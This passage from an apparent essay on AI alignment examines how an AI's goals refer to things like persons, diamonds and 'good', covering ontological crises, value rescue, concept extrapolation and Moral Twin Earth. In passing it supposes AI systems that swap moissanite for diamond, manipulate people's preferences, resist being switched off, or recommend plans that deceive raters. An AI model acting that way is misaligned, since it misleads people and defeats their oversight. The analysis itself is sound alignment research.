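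A disagreement about reference therefore matters most when the AI can produce the disputed thing, gains by doing so, and would leave people worse off. Heavy water is unlikely to matter because it costs far more than ordinary water, so an AI that supplies a city would have no reason to use it. An AI that furnishes flats might pass off wide armchairs as sofas, but few people would mind. Moissanite matters to someone who wants a vault full of diamond, because an AI could fill the vault with moissanite instead.

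### Uploads, altered humans and imitations

*Person* is a harder test than *diamond*, because much of what people value concerns persons and because technology could produce new things that might count as persons. An uploaded mind would be a program that copies a particular brain in enough detail to remember, plan and talk as the brain's owner did. An altered human might have edited genes or a brain implant that prevents grief. A superficial imitation produces a person's words and expressions without the processes that normally cause them.

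| Candidate | Latent-variable account | Externalism |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded mind | A person if the variable stands for a mind, but not if it stands for a living body | A person if the word refers to a kind of mind, but not if it refers to a biological species |
| Altered human | A person while enough of the usual role remains | A person if ancestry defines the kind, but unclear if inner structure does |
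| Cheap imitation | A person if the variable covers only behaviour, but not if it stands for what causes the behaviour | Not a person, if the kind depends on what lies behind the behaviour |

The accounts will probably agree about crude imitations of people. *The Pointers Problem* observes that people's values depend on internal differences between things that look the same, such as whether a smiling face is a rictus grin. This suggests that most people's variable stands for a hidden cause. Convergence also helps, since a model has to distinguish an imitation from a person to predict what the imitation will do when a conversation leaves its script. As an imitation improves, though, it may need to reproduce more of the processes behind a person's behaviour, and a good enough one might be hard to tell from an upload.

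Each account allows two answers about whether an upload is a person. John Locke distinguished a man, who is a living body organised in a certain way, from a person, who is a thinking being that can recognise itself at different times. Everyone he had met was both, and so are the examples people use to teach the word "person", so the qua problem returns. Convergence does not settle which of the two the word refers to, because an accurate model of human life would contain both.

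For an AI with the goal of making people content, removing their capacity for discontent might be easier than removing its causes. The AI could do this one gene at a time, over generations, and no single step would clearly turn a person into something else. An externalist who defines humans by ancestry would have to call the altered descendants people.

Even a complete theory of reference would not settle how to treat these beings. If philosophers established that "person" refers only to living human beings, an upload might still be able to suffer, and the word's meaning would be a poor reason to switch it off. If "person" referred to minds and a company copied a friendly upload a million times overnight, it would not follow that the copies should have a million votes. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone genetically engineering a humanoid race that strongly wants to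 be slaves but does not enjoy it. Even if its members were persons on both accounts, people would still have to work out their obligations to them.

An AI could learn exactly what "person" refers to and still have the wrong goal, because people's values may depend on a variable that they don't attach to that word, such as *can suffer*. People who object to cruelty to dogs, for example, do not think that dogs are persons. A defender of the latent-variable account could reply that it matters a great deal which variable *person* is, since the utility function takes latent variables as inputs, but *person* may not be the input that these values depend on.

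### Translating a goal into a new world model

People's picture of a person may change as they learn more, and so may an AI's. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its world model and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

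As in Kosoy's sketch, the agent scores each state of its new model by mapping it to a state of the old one. If the map is uncertain, it spreads a new state over several old ones, and the agent averages their scores. To find the map, de Blanc also constructs a map from the old model to the new one and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. A computer translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the prediction back and measures how far it differs from the new model's own prediction. It makes the same comparison in the other direction and for predictions of what the agent's sensors will show, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

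He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best pair of maps from ten searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

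The result is less natural for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, de Blanc's map would give that square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implied that any square was half as good as another.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also uses only the agent's actions and observations. If the old model could not distinguish an imitation from a person by any action or observation, the method would translate the imitation as a person. The method therefore applies the latent-variable account in its most literal form, and an externalist would reject the translation.

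*The AI is the model* gives a reason why translating one concept at a time may not work. To represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym, an AI that thinks in terms of atoms needs abstractions for *Charlie*, *go* and *gym*, none of which has a single correct level of abstraction. *Person* depends on *remember*, *want* and *feel*, and a mistake in one of these would carry over into the rest.

### Rescuing a value

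De Blanc's method is to look for a match in structure. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky instead proposes a principle about what an agent ought to value. If something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value what it consists of.

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth in the world, not only the feeling of it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could conclude that warmth does not really exist and despair, or it could conclude that this motion is what warmth was all along. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would one that cared about the motion of particles, so we cannot choose between them on grounds of consistency. Yudkowsky instead asks which response would seem more sensible to someone who is still confused, and he thinks few people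 would choose to end up valuing nothing.

By the same principle, people should not stop caring about happiness just because it consists of neurons firing. But a value may split if it turns out to cover two different things. If the species had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fires as a single thing, it might go on valuing both or change its mind about one. An upload could split *person* in a similar way.

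Sometimes the original value rested on a mistake. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who valued caloric, the fluid scientists once believed heat to be, go back to the feeling about warmth they had before they heard of caloric, and start again from there. They should not look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, someone who thinks persons matter because God gave each of them a soul, and then stops believing in souls, could go back to the concern for others that the belief was meant to explain.

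He also gives a reason not to go back too far. The belief that God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery, and someone who discarded everything that grew out of that belief might also discard their opposition to slavery. Arbital leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral theories an AI should preserve.

Yudkowsky suggests asking what someone would think if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. This test works well for heat, but for imitations the answer probably depends on the person's upbringing. A child who grew up among talking toys might think of them as persons, especially if the manufacturers encouraged it.

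### Keeping several versions of a concept

Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, propose that an AI should be able to safely extend a concept from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. Features and concepts shift as the world changes, a problem they call model splintering. *Concept extrapolation key posts* gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

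The platform game CoinRun shows how a goal can splinter. The player has to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fitted the training, and nothing had made the agents keep track of both possibilities.

Armstrong would have the AI generate both candidate goals, then either ask people which they meant or act cautiously on both. One cautious rule is to maximise log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the scores under the two candidates. In the example with 100 proposals, the chatbots score zero on the strict version, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the AI funds the proposal that helps 99 people.

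But the rule has a drawback. If the AI could divide its money between that proposal and the chatbots, and the results were proportional to what it spent, it would do best by spending almost half on the chatbots. Armstrong accepts a similar result, in which an AI that cannot tell whether people want happy humans or videos of happy humans would produce a lot of both.

Caution of this sort helps only if the right version is among the candidates. Asking people depends less on luck, but the AI has to explain the choice in terms they understand, which is easy with a coin but may be much harder with two internal quantities that have no names in any human language.

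### Should the person choose the translation?

In the sequel to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski considers what should happen to the values of the person who has built a morality around their ancestors' ghosts. He lists three ways they might react to learning that there are no ghosts. They could stop mentioning ghosts but continue to value honesty, diligence and their family. They could give up every value they had explained in terms of ghosts and keep only the rest, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could work out which values they would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

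No fact about ghosts makes one of these reactions correct. The person's behaviour also does not show which one they would endorse. If they have always lit incense for the ghosts, they may have done it partly to fit in with their neighbours or because they liked the smell.

Demski argues that the right translation therefore depends on the person's own standards. A latent variable may not correspond to anything that exists independently of the person's model, so the person decides what would count as a more accurate version of it. Suppose two people share every belief about ghosts, but one wants to preserve the old way of life and the other wants to be free of it. A single method for matching models would give both the same answer, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Demski allows that an AI might drop a variable such as *depression* altogether if people's standards favoured that.

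For *person*, this would give one translation to people who want to become uploads and another to people who think uploads are only recordings. It would not tell an AI what to do when both groups live in the same country. People's standards also use concepts that need translating. For example, "Count an upload as a person only if it is conscious" is clear only to an AI that already has the right concept of *conscious*.

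Making the translation depend on people's preferences also gives the AI a reason to change those preferences. An AI that wanted to help as many persons as possible could persuade everyone that chatbots are persons. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading and considers two ways to reduce it. The AI could serve people's preferences as they are at each moment, so that it gains nothing by changing them, but its goal would then change whenever people changed their minds. Or it could serve the preferences people had when they switched it on. This goal is stable, but the AI might prevent people from switching it off after they had changed their minds.

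### Moral Twin Earth

If value terms referred to something in the world, an AI might discover what they mean while relying less on people's preferences. Boyd applies his theory of reference to "good", and suggests that the word's use is regulated by a cluster of human goods that tend to support one another, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life. If he is right, an AI could investigate what is good much as chemists investigated water.

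The philosophers Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, and several related articles, challenge this with a variation on Putnam's example. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains the argument using the supposition that on Earth, the property that regulates "right" is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word in the same way to praise actions and decide what to do, but a different property regulates it, such as conformity to certain rules. The argument then runs:

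1. On Boyd's theory, "right" refers to maximising happiness on Earth and to conforming to the rules on Moral Twin Earth.
2. So if a visitor from Earth says that breaking a particular promise was right and a Twin Earther says that it was not, both can be speaking the truth.
3. But they seem to disagree.
4. So Boyd's theory is wrong about moral terms.

*Moral Kombat* gives an example in which Sonya says policies promoting gender inequality are wrong and Kano, from another world, says they are not. If their words refer to different properties, they are talking past each other.

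The argument is persuasive largely because of the comparison with water. Once Oscar and his counterpart learned about H₂O and XYZ, they would readily accept that they had been talking about different liquids. But Sonya and Kano could learn everything about what regulates each other's words and still want to argue about the policies. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* summarises the objection as the claim that causal theories of reference are plausible for names and natural-kind terms but not for moral terms.

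Some of Boyd's defenders accept that the speakers do not disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses this reply. Jorn Sonderholm tries to show that intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Intuitions about an imaginary planet may not be worth much, but the reply also implies that two communities on Earth would not be disagreeing either if different properties had regulated their moral words, which is harder to accept.

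A defender of Boyd can add that people may conflict without contradicting each other. Sonya wants to abolish the policies and Kano wants to keep them, and they go on arguing because they cannot both succeed. But a defender who says this concedes that knowing what their words refer to would not end the argument.

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends a different, Aristotelian kind of naturalism. It treats Moral Twin Earth as a new version of G. E. Moore's argument that, whatever natural property a thing has, we can still ask whether it is really good. It replies with Peter Geach's view that the meaning of "good", like that of "big", depends on the noun it goes with. A good knife cuts well, and what makes a good human life depends on what humans are. Twin Earthers with a different psychology might then have a different good without any conflict over the meaning of the word. On this view,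 it matters what kind of thing an upload is, because a good life for an upload could be quite unlike a good life for a human.

### If "good" is not a natural abstraction

Lewis's idea that some referents are more eligible than others suggests one more reply. If a single natural property closely fit how speakers on both planets use "right", both words could refer to it, and Sonya and Kano would be disagreeing about the same thing. A natural abstraction would be a good candidate for that property. Any group whose members depend on one another has a use for concepts such as *harm*, *promise* and *cheat*, so other accurate minds might well share approximate versions of them.

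They would be less likely to share the weights that people give to a broken promise against a small harm. Those weights depend on people's sympathies and fears, and Yudkowsky expects the least overlap for concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. If the weights are not part of any natural abstraction, an AI cannot find *good* by looking for what every accurate model contains. It would need to represent *good* as a fact about people, as it might represent felt heat. As the chatbots show, a goal that agrees with people's values in nearly every ordinary case may not be close enough for an AI that searches widely.

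Boyd's theory also has an awkward consequence for what such an AI tells people. If its training rewarded it for calling plans "good" whenever human raters approved of them, approval would regulate its use of the word. On Boyd's theory, the AI's statement "this plan is good" might then mean that raters would approve of the plan, which could be true even if the plan deceives them. A defender of Kripke's theory could answer that the AI learned the word from people, so its word refers to whatever theirs does. The AI's statement would then be false, but that would not stop the AI from recommending the plan.

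Demski suggests giving an AI the aim of cooperating with people's goals before it knows in detail what those goals are. The AI then doesn't need to find a ready-made concept of *good* in its world model, but it still has to work out whose goals to serve and how to combine them. Even if it could predict exactly what Sonya and Kano would each call right, someone would still have to decide what it should do about the policies.
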